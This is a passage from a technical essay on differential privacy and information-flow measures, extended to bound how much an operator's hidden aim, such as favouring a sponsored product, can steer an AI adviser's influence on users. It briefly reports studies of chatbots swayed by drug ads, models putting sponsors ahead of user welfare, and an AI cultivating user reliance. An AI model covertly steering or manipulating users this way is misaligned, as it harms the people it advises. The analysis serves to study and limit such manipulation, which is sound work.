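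Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that the worst prior assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two secrets that are easiest to tell apart. They also prove that β* = 1 − T, where T is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of outputs under any two secrets. Under that prior, the best guess is wrong with probability 1/2 before the output is seen and (1 − T)/2 afterward, so their ratio, β, is 1 − T.

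There is a short argument that no other prior gives a lower β. Let x* be the most probable secret beforehand. For any other secret x and any output y,

π(x) p(y|x) ≤ π(x*) p(y|x*) + π(x) · (the amount, if any, by which p(y|x) exceeds p(y|x*)).

For each x, these excesses sum to at most T over all outputs. The chance of a correct guess is therefore at most π(x*) + T·(1 − π(x*)), and the chance of a wrong guess is at least (1 − T)(1 − π(x*)). Before the output, the chance of a wrong guess was 1 − π(x*), so β is at least 1 − T.

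For two adjacent inputs, ε-differential privacy limits T to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), and randomised response reaches this limit. At ε = 1, T is at most 0.46. Yeom and colleagues' earlier limit on membership inference, e^ε − 1, exceeds 1 at this ε, so it excludes no possible value.

A mechanism can leak less than its ε allows. For a count with Laplace noise, β* is e^(−ε/2), so at ε = 1 membership inference succeeds at most 70% of the time, rather than the 73% in the table. The rare-answer mechanism has twice the ε of the coin-flip survey, but its β* is 0.992, compared with 0.5 for the survey.

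### What testing can and cannot show

A successful attack on a model gives a lower limit on its ε. Differential privacy requires an attack's detection rate to be at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, so

ε ≥ ln(detection rate / false-alarm rate).

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with Alice's record and 1,000 without it. An attack labels 600 of the first group and 100 of the second as trained with her record. The observed ratio is 6, and ln 6 ≈ 1.8. After allowing for chance variation, the auditor can be fairly confident that ε is at least 1.6. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, this result would be strong evidence of a mistake in the proof or the code.

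If the developer had claimed ε = 8, the result would be consistent with the claim but would not confirm it, because the attack might be weak or Alice's record might be less exposed than someone else's. The number of trials also limits what an audit can find. Even if the attack were right about all 2,000 models, the auditor could conclude only that ε was at least about 5.8, because 1,000 trials cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The Topics study measured a factor of 32, against a theoretical maximum of 66, but this result is also specific to its data, and other users might be less safe than those in the AOL logs.

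An upper limit on ε has to come from a proof about how the system works, because no number of outside tests can establish one. Suppose a system ignores its data except once in a billion runs, when it prints all of it. An auditor who runs it a million times has a 0.1% chance of seeing this, yet the system's ε is infinite. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out that for this reason nobody can reliably estimate ε for a system whose workings are hidden. β* is easier to estimate because an event with probability one in a billion changes it by at most one in a billion.

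### Is the worst case too strict?

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues argue that differential privacy is often too strict for machine learning and for hiding patterns in network traffic, because it protects against every possible threat and requires a lot of noise. Bayes security measures protection against one threat, averaged over the outputs, so a designer can sometimes use less noise. Bun and colleagues also think worst-case guarantees can reduce accuracy too much. They note that membership inference is not a convincing threat to a census, which is meant to include everyone.

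An alternative, *demographic coherence*, tests whether a release leads to different predictions about people in the data than about similar people outside it. The data holder splits a dataset at random and produces the release from one half. Someone then uses the release to build a predictor that scores each person from −1 to 1, for example on how likely they are to have some illness. If the release reveals only general patterns, the scores should have nearly the same distribution in both halves, including within subgroups. The test doesn't depend on whether the predictions are accurate, since a confident but false prediction can also harm someone.

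Bun and colleagues prove that differential privacy with a small enough ε guarantees demographic coherence. To keep the difference between the distributions under 0.1 in 99% of cases, their theorem requires ε to be at most about 0.02 times a constant. They acknowledge that this is probably too small for most uses. Demographic coherence is weaker than differential privacy, but how to achieve it with less noise in practice remains an open problem.

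Both alternatives can also allow serious harm to a few people, through releases that differential privacy rules out. A mechanism that publishes each person's full record with probability 1 in 1,000 has a β* of 0.999, close to perfect. Bun and colleagues acknowledge that demographic coherence can permit publishing a small part of the dataset unprotected.

A guarantee designed for one adversary can also fail when more data become available. Alvim and colleagues considered an adversary who knows each student's city, school and level of education, and wants to find that student's record in Brazil's 2014 school census. The chance of success was 4.25% with that census alone. INEP then published three more years of data with the same permanent code for each student, and the chance rose to 45.60%. A 2014 assessment based only on the data then available would have missed most of the risk. Four annual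 releases of statistics, each at ε = 0.5, would together have satisfied differential privacy at ε = 2, whatever other data an adversary obtained.

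## What would a bound on an AI's influence over a person's beliefs guarantee?

In a data release, the danger comes from whoever reads the output, but when someone asks an AI for advice, the reader is the one at risk, because the answer may serve somebody else, such as an advertiser. The tools of differential privacy still apply if the AI's *aim* replaces the secret. An aim here is anything an operator can set to make the messages promote some outcome, such as a hidden instruction to favour a product. An AI can have an aim in this sense without having wishes of its own.

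### Facts and aims

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot whether to buy a certain laptop. The table gives the probability that the chatbot recommends it.

| | Aim: advise the shopper | Aim: sell this laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop suits the shopper | 90% | 92% |
| It does not | 10% | 60% |

The message depends on both the facts and the aim, and each dependence is a separate channel. The channel from the facts to the message measures how much the chatbot informs the shopper. With the aim fixed at "advise the shopper", a recommendation is nine times as likely when the laptop is suitable as when it is not, so a recommendation is substantial evidence that the laptop is suitable. How much the aim steers the message is measured by the channel from the aim to the message. If the laptop is unsuitable, the chatbot is six times as likely to recommend it under the sales aim as under the advising aim.

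A tight limit on how much a chatbot's recommendations can depend on the facts would make its advice nearly worthless. At ε = 0.1, a chatbot that recommended unsuitable laptops 47.5% of the time could recommend suitable ones at most 52.5% of the time. A limit on how much the recommendations can depend on the sales aim need not make them less informative. A chatbot that ignored the aim would have ε = 0 with respect to it, and could still recommend suitable laptops 90% of the time and unsuitable ones 10% of the time, which is as informative as before.

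Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove a bound for the channel from the facts. In their model, an AI sees a string of bits and sends a signal about them to a user, who knows only how likely each string is and tries to guess the bits. The AI tries to get the user to guess 1 as often as possible, and several ways of signalling may achieve this equally well. Even with the one that helps the user most, the user gets at most 1.5 times as many bits right as without a signal. If the bits are independent, the signal doesn't increase the number of correct guesses at all. The bound limits how useful a misaligned adviser can be, but not how many guesses it can change.

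### From messages to choices

The definition of differential privacy needs little rewriting to cover aims. For any facts f, any two aims a and a′ from a stated list, and any set S of messages, it requires

Pr[message ∈ S | f, do(aim = a)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[message ∈ S | f, do(aim = a′)].

As with Ada's record, do(aim = a) means someone sets the aim and leaves everything else alone. The laptop chatbot has ε = ln 6 ≈ 1.79.

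The list of aims should include one that the person would accept, such as "advise the shopper". If it contains only "sell laptop A" and "sell laptop B", a chatbot that recommends the most expensive model to everyone has ε = 0.

Now let z be anything the person might believe or do after reading the message, and let Pr[z|y] be the probability that message y leads to z. With the facts fixed,

Pr[z | a] = Σ_y p(y|a) · Pr[z|y] ≤ e^ε · Σ_y p(y|a′) · Pr[z|y] = e^ε · Pr[z | a′].

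This is the post-processing argument with a person as the processor. It holds even if the person is gullible or stubborn, or misreads the message entirely, as long as Pr[z|y] is the same under both aims.

The same step works for payoffs. Suppose the outcome z is worth u(z) to someone, and u is never negative. Multiplying each side by u(z) and adding up over all outcomes gives

expected payoff under a ≤ e^ε · expected payoff under a′.

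Pai and Roth define differential privacy by this inequality in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013). Their definition is equivalent to the usual one, because if the payoff is 1 for outputs in S and 0 for all others, the expected payoff is the probability that the output is in S.

If neutral advice would bring a laptop maker $1 million in sales, advice given with a sales aim could bring at most about $1.105 million when ε = 0.1. The maker therefore has no reason to pay more than about $105,000 for that aim. The bound also applies to harms to the person advised. If 2% of patients would suffer some injury after neutral medical advice, at most about 2.2% would under any other aim on the list. The Miracle theorem set no such limit on Alice's loss when the insurer refused her.

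When payoffs can be negative, the bound on the ratio of expected payoffs no longer holds, as with the insurer. The difference between expected payoffs is still at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) times the gap between the best and worst payoffs. At ε = 0.1 that is about 5% of the gap, so a broker who gains $300 from one decision and loses $100 from the other can raise the expected profit by at most about $20.

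For a single choice, two limits apply at once. The probability of making the choice can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, and the probability of not making it can shrink by at most the same factor. If the choice has probability p under a neutral aim, its probability under another aim is at most the smaller of

p·e^ε and 1 − (1 − p)·e^(−ε).

At p = 50% and ε = 0.1, the first is 55.3% and the second is 54.8%, so the maximum is 54.8%. By the same reasoning, the minimum is 45.2%.

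| Chance of the choice under a neutral aim | Range at ε = 0.1 | Range at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90% to 1.11% | 0.37% to 2.7% |
| 10% | 9.0% to 11.1% | 3.7% to 27.2% |
| 50% | 45.2% to 54.8% | 18.4% to 81.6% |
| 90% | 88.9% to 91.0% | 72.8% to 96.3% |

The one-record bound also applies, with the AI's aim as the record. At ε = 0.1, the aim affects the person's choice so little that someone who sees only the choice, and considers two aims equally likely, can correctly guess which one the AI had with probability at most 0.525.

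A shift of five percentage points may matter little for one shopper but decide an election. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently, and each is equally likely to choose either candidate. If an AI moves each voter's probability of choosing one candidate from 50% to 54.8%, that candidate's chance of winning rises from 50% to 99.9%. This is consistent with the guarantee because the winner depends on the messages to all 1,001 voters, and their values of ε add up to about 100. The guarantee still limits the candidate's expected vote share to 54.8%.

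### What has to count as a message

The derivation assumes that the aim affects the person only through the messages the bound covers. A company that runs a chatbot may also rank search results, set prices or place adverts. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." This amounts to claiming noninterference from advertiser to answer, or ε = 0. Even if the claim holds exactly, it does not limit how much advertisers influence users' beliefs, because users see the ad as well as the answer.

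Requiring a finite ε can also rule out honest disclosure. Suppose a chatbot admits to being paid for its recommendation whenever it has the sales aim, and never otherwise. The admission has probability zero under the neutral aim, so no finite ε is possible, even though the shopper may need the admission to discount the advice. A designer could apply the bound to the recommendation alone, but the guarantee would then no longer cover everything the shopper does, because the disclosure could also affect the shopper's actions.

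The facts held fixed must be the shopper's question and the reviews available to find, rather than the reviews the chatbot found. A chatbot with a sales aim might search only for favourable reviews and then summarise them fairly. If the reviews it found were held fixed, its summary might look the same under either aim, and the comparison would miss the aim's effect on the search.

### Conversations

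In a conversation, the AI can adapt each message to what the person has already said. *Adaptive composition* covers this case. The probability of a whole transcript is a product, with one factor for each of the AI's messages and one for each of the person's replies, and each factor may depend on everything said before it. Given the conversation so far, the person's replies don't depend on the AI's aim, so their factors cancel in the ratio of the transcript's probabilities under two aims. If changing the aim changes the probability of each AI message by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever was said before, then it changes the probability of a transcript with k AI messages by at most a factor of e^(kε).

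Tailoring therefore adds nothing beyond this total if ε holds for every possible history. A test on people's opening questions would not establish that it does, because the AI might treat all newcomers alike and steer only those who had mentioned being lonely or short of money.

Ten exchanges at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1. A choice with a 50% probability under a neutral aim could then have a probability anywhere from 18.4% to 81.6%.

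Adding up ε overstates the danger here. For any two aims, randomised response is the most revealing mechanism with a given ε, so someone could generate each of the AI's messages from the history so far and a coin flip that indicates the true aim with probability 52.5%. Ten messages can therefore have no more influence than ten such flips, which can raise the probability of a choice from 50% to at most 62.3%.

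| Exchanges at ε = 0.1 | Range from adding up ε | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2% to 54.8% | 45.2% to 54.8% |
| 10 | 18.4% to 81.6% | 37.7% to 62.3% |
| 100 | 0.002% to 99.998% | about 16% to 84% |
| 1,000 | practically anything | about 0.1% to 99.9% |

Someone who has ten exchanges a day with a chatbot reaches 1,000 in just over three months. By then, even the exactly calculated bound gives practically no protection unless ε per exchange is far below 0.1.

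### Contamination and undue influence

Computer security has long studied the channel from aim to message as *integrity*, the requirement that untrusted inputs not corrupt trusted outputs. *Quantification of integrity* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2014) proposes ways to measure failures of integrity. One is *contamination*, the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, which is the dual of leakage. The paper defines it as the mutual information between the untrusted input and the trusted output, given the trusted input.

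For the laptop chatbot, the aim is the untrusted input and the facts are the trusted one. If both aims are equally likely, and the laptop is equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable, the contamination is about 0.11 bits. Nearly all of it comes from unsuitable laptops, since the sales aim hardly changes what the chatbot says about suitable ones.

Another of their measures, *channel suppression*, is the amount of information about a channel's inputs that is missing from its outputs. It suits the channel from the facts to the recommendation. Whether the laptop suits the shopper is one bit of information, of which the recommendation leaves out 0.47 bits under the advising aim and 0.89 bits under the sales aim. The shopper minds receiving too little information. Clarkson and Schneider find no interesting counterpart to suppression in the study of secrecy, where a data holder seldom minds if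 an adversary receives too little.

Contamination is an average over messages and depends on how likely each aim is, so it must be converted before it can limit anyone's choice. An earlier paper, *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (2009), by James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song, uses a worst-case measure. They wanted to detect attacks in which data from the network take control of a server. Existing tools raised an alarm whenever such data affected which instruction the server would run next, but ordinary requests do this too, so there were many false alarms.

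Newsome and colleagues asked instead how many different values an attacker could produce at that point in the program. For a deterministic program, the base-2 logarithm of this number is the channel capacity in bits. A request that selects one of eight routines has 3 bits of influence, while an attack that can make a 32-bit program jump to any address has 32 bits. The method separated attacks from false alarms in reports from real servers, including ones hit by the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms.

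Counting possible outcomes works for servers because a legitimate request can lead to only a few, while a successful attack can lead to billions. But advice is often about a choice between two options, and one bit of influence is enough to control that choice completely.

### Limiting the gain from a lie

The result closest to the e^ε guarantee comes from *mechanism design*, the area of economics that studies rules, such as those of auctions, that lead to good outcomes even though the participants have their own interests. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) showed that a differentially private rule gives participants little reason to lie, because no one's report has much effect on the outcome.

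Suppose a company sells copies of a program at a single price and asks two buyers the most they would pay. Ann would pay $10 and Ben $4. A price of $10 brings in $10 and a price of $4 brings in $8, so the company charges $10. If Ann claims she would pay only $4, the price drops to $4 and she saves $6. McSherry and Talwar instead have the company choose the price at random using the exponential mechanism, which makes prices with higher revenue more likely. A false bid then changes the probability of each price by a factor of at most e^ε.

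*Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (University of Pennsylvania, 2014) gives a one-line proof. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected payoff from telling the truth is at least e^(−ε) times the expected payoff from lying. Since e^(−ε) is at least 1 − ε, lying gains at most ε. Ann's payoff is never more than $10, so at ε = 0.1 she can gain at most $1 by lying. The limit on differences used for the broker is tighter and gives a maximum of about 50 cents.

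So much randomness would ruin an auction with only two buyers because the rule could hardly respond to either bid. The loss is small with many buyers, since Pai and Roth show that the expected revenue shortfall relative to the best single price grows only like (log n)/ε for n buyers, while revenue can grow in proportion to n. The guarantee also covers k buyers who lie together, with kε in place of ε, and extends to repeated auctions by ordinary composition.

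In the auction, the inequality limits how much a person's report can distort a machine's decision. The same inequality can limit how much an operator, through the aim it gives a machine, distorts the decisions of people the machine advises. In both cases, it removes the gain from manipulation, so no one has to detect the manipulation.

Pai and Roth also describe a drawback. If no report makes much difference, any report, true or false, is nearly optimal. An auctioneer can give buyers a reason to be honest by making bids binding, so that those who exaggerate may have to pay more than the program is worth to them. A bound on an AI's influence has a corresponding drawback, because it limits good aims as strictly as bad ones. Suppose one operator tells a chatbot to discourage smoking and another gives no such instruction. If both aims are on the list, the first operator can reduce the expected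 number of smokers by a factor of at most e^ε.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a regulator that learns about people and tailors financial incentives to them. It bounds what someone can gain by imitating another type of person. The bound depends on the *total variation* between the incentives the two types would receive, the same measure of difference that determines Bayes security. More personalisation therefore leaves more room for manipulation. The potential for manipulation also grows with the number of interactions, but at most linearly.

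### Bounds for AI systems

Little work from 2025 or 2026 bounds an AI's influence over people in this way. The closest is *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), which models an AI that can only give advice. At each step, the person follows the advice with probability r and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The advice can therefore change the probability of any next action by at most r. Oberman writes ε for r, but this is not the ε of differential privacy.

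A limit certified on the first day can soon become useless because r can grow. In Oberman's model, each message can close part of the gap between r and 1, though r can fall again with disuse. If each message closes 5% of the remaining gap and nothing decays, r rises from 10% to 93% in 50 exchanges. Cultivating reliance benefits the AI only if the interaction lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI rewarded for approval in each round does best by cultivating reliance in sessions of 16 rounds, but not in sessions of 15.

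Losses can accumulate even when the AI's influence at each step has a fixed limit. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 to the person and counts for 99% as much as the one before, so the total is at most 100. If the AI can shift the probabilities at each step by at most 0.1%, Oberman's bound allows a loss of 10, and if the limit is 1%, it allows a loss of all 100. Oberman finds that an outside cap on r limits how much of their control people can lose. Wiping the AI's memory often enough also removes the incentive to cultivate reliance, he finds, but neither measure recovers what the person has already lost.

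A limit on the messages has an advantage over a limit on reliance, because the e^ε guarantee holds even for someone who obeys every word. The limit on messages also covers a tactic that Oberman describes, in which a message builds reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. Checking the recommendations would not reveal this tactic, but if flattery is more common under one aim than another, the difference counts towards ε.

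Other recent papers adapt the older measures. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a formula like the one for contamination to measure how much an AI's arguments reveal about a hidden variable irrelevant to the question under debate. *AgentSecBench* (2026), which provides a benchmark but no bound, restates noninterference for AI agents, which read web pages and other text that an attacker may have written.

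Experiments on chatbots, like attacks on trained models, can give a lower limit on ε. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) reports an experiment that tested 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Chance variation aside, the averages could differ this much only if at least one model had an ε of ln(47.6/35) ≈ 0.31 or more from the ad to its answer. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a majority of the models they tested put company incentives ahead of the user's welfare in many situations. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much. To get a limit on ε from that figure, we would need to know how often the model recommends the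 same product without a sponsor.

Telling a model to ignore its sponsor does not reliably lower ε. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), seven models were each given a secret word and told to write a story without revealing it. All seven leaked information about the word through the themes and phrases they chose. When a stronger instruction told them to avoid anything associated with the word, most avoided the topic so consistently that the avoidance was itself a clue.

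An operator can get ε = 0 by keeping the aim away from the model, for instance by generating the answer before any advertiser's material enters the system. This is ordinary noninterference, and an engineer can check it by tracing where the data go. It works only when the aim arrives as a separate input, so it does not help if training has already made the model favour the operator's products.

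## Can someone be steered while little information leaks?

A limit on leakage restricts how much a message can improve its reader's guesses or decisions. The sender may care only about which decision the reader makes, and that decision can change completely while the leakage stays at zero. The standard example comes from *Bayesian persuasion*, a branch of economics that studies how to influence a rational person by choosing what evidence they see.

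### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena. The judge knows how the investigation works, and the law requires the prosecutor to report its full outcome, so the prosecutor cannot lie or hide a result. The investigation that produces the most convictions is this channel:

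| Defendant | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| guilty | 1 | 0 |
| innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. This investigation returns "guilty" for 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty. A "guilty" result therefore leaves the judge 50% sure of guilt, which makes both verdicts equally good to her, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. (If she didn't, the prosecutor could persuade her by lowering 3/7 slightly.) She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead her to convict only 30%.

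The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the evidence. The evidence changes her errors from acquitting the 30% of defendants who are guilty to convicting an equal number who are innocent. The min-entropy leakage is therefore log₂(0.7/0.7) = 0. That figure is specific to her prior. The channel's min-capacity is log₂(11/7) ≈ 0.65 bits, and a judge who was right 50% of the time without the evidence would be right 79% of the time with it.

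The prosecutor's gain, at 1 per conviction, rises from 0 to 0.6, an infinite factor. The Miracle theorem still holds, because it limits this factor only for the party who sees the output and picks the action. That party is the judge, and her gain doesn't grow. If the prosecutor could pick the verdict, he would convict everyone with or without evidence, so his leakage would be zero too. He gains because the judge is nearly indifferent between the verdicts when she is about 50% sure, so a small change in her belief can change her verdict with almost no effect on her own gain.

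There is still a limit to how far he can steer her. If she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, her posteriors average to her prior:

Σ_y p(y) · p(x|y) = Σ_y π(x) · p(y|x) = π(x).

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, because for any set of posteriors with the right average, some investigation produces it. Suppose the judge convicts only when she assigns guilt a probability of at least t. If she convicts a fraction q of defendants, they contribute at least qt to the average posterior of 0.3, so q is at most 0.3/t. That limit is 60% for t = 0.5 and 33% for t = 0.9. When t = 0.9, at least nine in ten of the people she convicts are guilty.

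The prosecutor also benefits from being unable to conceal results, because the judge doesn't need to allow for hidden ones. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who commits publicly to one experiment but can run others in private and disclose only the helpful ones. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by being selective, the sender cannot do as well as under full commitment. The prosecutor would gain nothing from extra tests, though, because an "innocent" result is conclusive and a "guilty" result already secures the conviction.

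### Limiting dependence on the facts

Suppose a rule requires that the probability of any result differ by a factor of at most e^ε between guilty and innocent defendants. By Bayes' rule, a result can then multiply the judge's odds of guilt by at most e^ε. The odds start at 3 to 7 and must reach even for the judge to convict, so ε must be at least ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With a smaller ε, no permitted investigation can get a Bayesian judge to convict.

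Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Bayesian Persuasion*, work out how much a self-interested sender can achieve under such a rule. For a yes-or-no fact with prior probability μ, every posterior has to lie between

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)·e^ε) and μ / (μ + (1 − μ)·e^(−ε)),

and the sender never needs more than two different signals. The table applies their formulas to the prosecutor. The last column gives the judge's accuracy with the most helpful investigation that the rule allows, which is randomised response.

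| ε | Most convictions the prosecutor can get | Judge's accuracy with that investigation | Judge's accuracy with the most helpful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 | 42% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 45% | 70% | 73% |
| 2 | 55% | 70% | 88% |
| no limit | 60% | 70% | 100% |

Any ε low enough to stop the prosecutor from changing this judge's verdict also stops honest evidence from changing it, which makes that evidence useless to her. Full disclosure is impossible at any finite ε.

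The protection can also weaken sharply when the limit is loosened slightly. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an auctioneer wants to sell advertising space to an advertiser, who buys only if at least 50% sure that the viewer is a target customer. The advertiser is initially just under 47.5% sure. Without any limit, the auctioneer can make the sale 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the auctioneer can never make it. If the rule lets probabilities exceed the limit by a δ of 0.01, the auctioneer can make the sale 54% of the time, even with ε lowered to 0.095.

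Schmutte and Yoder (2022), in *Information Design for Differential Privacy*, study the opposite case, a publisher who wants the data to be as useful as possible to readers. They show that when the records are independent and identically distributed, noise that depends only on the true count is always optimal for publishing that count. The same ε limit applies to this publisher and the auctioneer, because the definition of differential privacy doesn't depend on the sender's goals.

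A different measure of leakage would not solve the problem. The prosecutor's investigation is equivalent to learning the truth and then changing three in seven "innocent" results to "guilty". This makes it a refinement of full disclosure, so full disclosure leaks at least as much under every measure that post-processing cannot increase. Any cap on such a measure that rules out the prosecutor's investigation therefore also rules out full disclosure.

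### Limiting dependence on the aim

The channel from aim to message gives a better result if we compare the prosecutor with a source that always reports the truth. When the defendant is innocent, the truthful source never reports "guilty", while the prosecutor's investigation does so with probability 3/7. The ratio is infinite, so any finite limit ε on this channel rules out the prosecutor's investigation but allows full disclosure, which has ε = 0.

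This success depends on the choice of baseline. The next table gives the smallest ε at which each source would be allowed under several baselines. It uses a one-way version of the definition, in which, whatever the facts, no result can be more than e^ε times as probable as it is under the baseline. This one-way limit is enough to bound how much more often any outcome occurs.

| Baseline | ε for full disclosure | ε for the prosecutor's investigation |
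|---|---|---|
| always truthful | 0 | infinite |
| right 99% of the time | 0.01 | 3.76 |
| right 70% of the time | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| the prosecutor's own investigation | 0.56 | 0 |
| always reports "innocent" | infinite | infinite |

Full disclosure and maximising convictions count as equally large departures from a baseline source that is right 70% of the time. The usual two-way definition is worse, because full disclosure never makes mistakes and the definition would therefore prohibit it under any baseline that sometimes does.

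The comparison also has to hold the defendant's guilt or innocence fixed. Across all defendants, the prosecutor's investigation reports "guilty" 60% of the time, and a truthful source does so 30% of the time. An auditor who saw the reports but didn't know who was guilty would find a ratio of only 2, or ε ≈ 0.69.

The same problem arises if we treat the aim as a secret to protect. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (Xu and Zhao, 2025) describes how to find the most informative signals that reveal only a limited amount about a sensitive variable. The method first releases the permitted information about that variable, then as much other information as possible without revealing any more about it. If the sensitive variable is the aim and is unrelated to guilt, full disclosure is allowed. But at ε = ln 2 the prosecutor's investigation is allowed too, because the limit covers only what a report reveals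 about the aim to someone who doesn't know the facts.

Liu (2025), in *Worst-Case Privacy*, designs recommendations under a similar limit on likelihood ratios. A credit agency advises a lender on whom to accept, but its advice must not reveal much about an applicant's demographic group. The best rule sets a permitted range for the groups' rejection rates. If a group's rate is outside that range, the agency recommends more or fewer of its members to bring it back inside. Liu's measure can also give some distinctions more weight than others, since revealing that someone has HIV rather than being healthy, for instance, may be more harmful than revealing that they have a fever. Liu regards these weights as the designer's normative judgements. Choosing the baseline for a limit on influence requires the same kind of judgement.

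### Choosing a baseline

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for how much an AI may change a person's preferences. The budget limits how far the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy can differ from those under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total over time. The appropriate baseline depends on the context, and may be minimal intervention in some settings or a human tutor in education.

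If we applied this budget to beliefs instead of preferences, the prosecutor would use none of it, because the judge's posteriors average 30% under every investigation. The prosecutor steers her by spreading her beliefs out, to 0% for some defendants and 50% for others, which a comparison of averages misses. *Constructive Alignment* also requires that the expected error in a person's factual beliefs not increase. The prosecutor meets that condition too, since the judge's error falls from 0.21 to 0.15 under the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0).

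Beliefs can change without any deliberate influence, so a person's starting beliefs are a simpler but less accurate baseline. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) simulated how populations of language models change their stance on eight claims. Even without a campaign, the average stance drifted towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. When campaigns competed over a claim about the MMR vaccine, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the total change. Using the starting stance as the baseline would have meant attributing the whole change to the campaigns.

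### When a message does harm

A judge who understands her evidence cannot lose by seeing it, on average, because she can always ignore it. In terms of g-vulnerability,

V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) p(y|x) g(w, x) ≥ max_w Σ_y Σ_x π(x) p(y|x) g(w, x) = V_g(X).

The inequality holds because choosing the best action separately for each output is at least as good as choosing one action for all of them. It applies to every gain function, even if the person who designed the evidence wants to exploit the person receiving it. So if a source leaves someone worse off on average, by their own standards, than they would have been without a message, they must have misjudged either the source or the odds they started with.

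The inequality doesn't protect anyone else. The judge loses nothing by seeing the prosecutor's evidence, but 43% of innocent defendants now get convicted.

In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider measure information flow by the accuracy of an observer's beliefs, which may be wrong, instead of by their certainty. If an observer assigns probability b to the true secret before seeing the output and b′ afterwards, the flow is log₂(b′/b) bits. A negative flow is *misinformation*. In one of their examples, a program outputs a secret bit correctly 99% of the time and flips it otherwise. An observer who starts at 50% gains 0.99 bits from a correct output. A flipped output lowers the probability of the truth from 50% to 1%, for a flow of −5.64 bits. The Shannon entropy of the observer's belief falls by 0.92 bits in both cases, because the observer ends up 99% sure of the answer,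 whether it is right or wrong.

By this measure, the prosecutor misinforms the judge about some defendants, even though the judge understands the investigation perfectly. When an innocent defendant gets a "guilty" result, the judge's belief in that person's innocence falls from 70% to 50%, a flow of −0.49 bits. The average flow over all defendants is +0.28 bits, which is the mutual information.

Now suppose an informant says "guilty" about every defendant, and the judge believes this informant always tells the truth. She convicts everyone and is right 30% of the time, down from 70%. Clarkson and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the program works. If so, a program without randomness can never misinform, because its output can't rule out the true secret and so never lowers the probability the observer assigns to it. This informant can therefore mislead only a judge who is wrong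 about how the informant answers.

If we drop the assumption, the flow for an innocent defendant is minus infinity, because the judge ends up giving the truth a probability of zero. Clarkson and colleagues avoid infinite values by requiring observers to start by giving every possibility some minimum probability. That would not help here, because the judge is mistaken about the source.

*Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information* (Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone, 2016) combines an observer's beliefs with min-entropy leakage. The observer guesses according to those beliefs, but the measure uses the true probability that the guess is right. The paper assumes that the observer knows the channel but may have a wrong prior. If we extend the measure to a judge who is wrong about the channel, the leakage from the informant is log₂(0.3/0.7) ≈ −1.22 bits.

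A wrong prior can cause harm even without that extension. Suppose the judge sees the prosecutor's original evidence and still thinks 30% of defendants are guilty, when the true figure is 5%. Without evidence, she acquits everyone and is right 95% of the time. The evidence lowers her accuracy to about 59%, so the leakage is −0.68 bits.

The informant's message is the same for every defendant, so it satisfies noninterference with respect to the facts. A trusted source can therefore raise the conviction rate from 0 to 100% even under the strictest limit on how much its message depends on the facts. The earlier threshold of 0.85 protects only a judge who knows how little the evidence depends on guilt.

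Limiting how much a source's reports can depend on its aim also protects the trusting judge. If the baseline source wrongly reports "guilty" for 1% of innocent defendants, then at ε = 0.1 no permitted source can do so for more than about 1.1%, and a judge who believes every report would convict at most that share of them. The informant, who reports "guilty" for every innocent defendant, would need an ε of at least ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

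### Informing and manipulating

A common objection to all such limits is that manipulation differs from honest persuasion in kind, not in the size of its effect. A true warning that a medicine is contaminated should change what almost every patient does, while a lie can be manipulative even if it changes only one customer's mind in a hundred. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy, in contrast to rational persuasion, which appeals to reasoning and evidence. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging the ethics of influence, similarly treats influence as acceptable unless it has a property that makes it wrongful.

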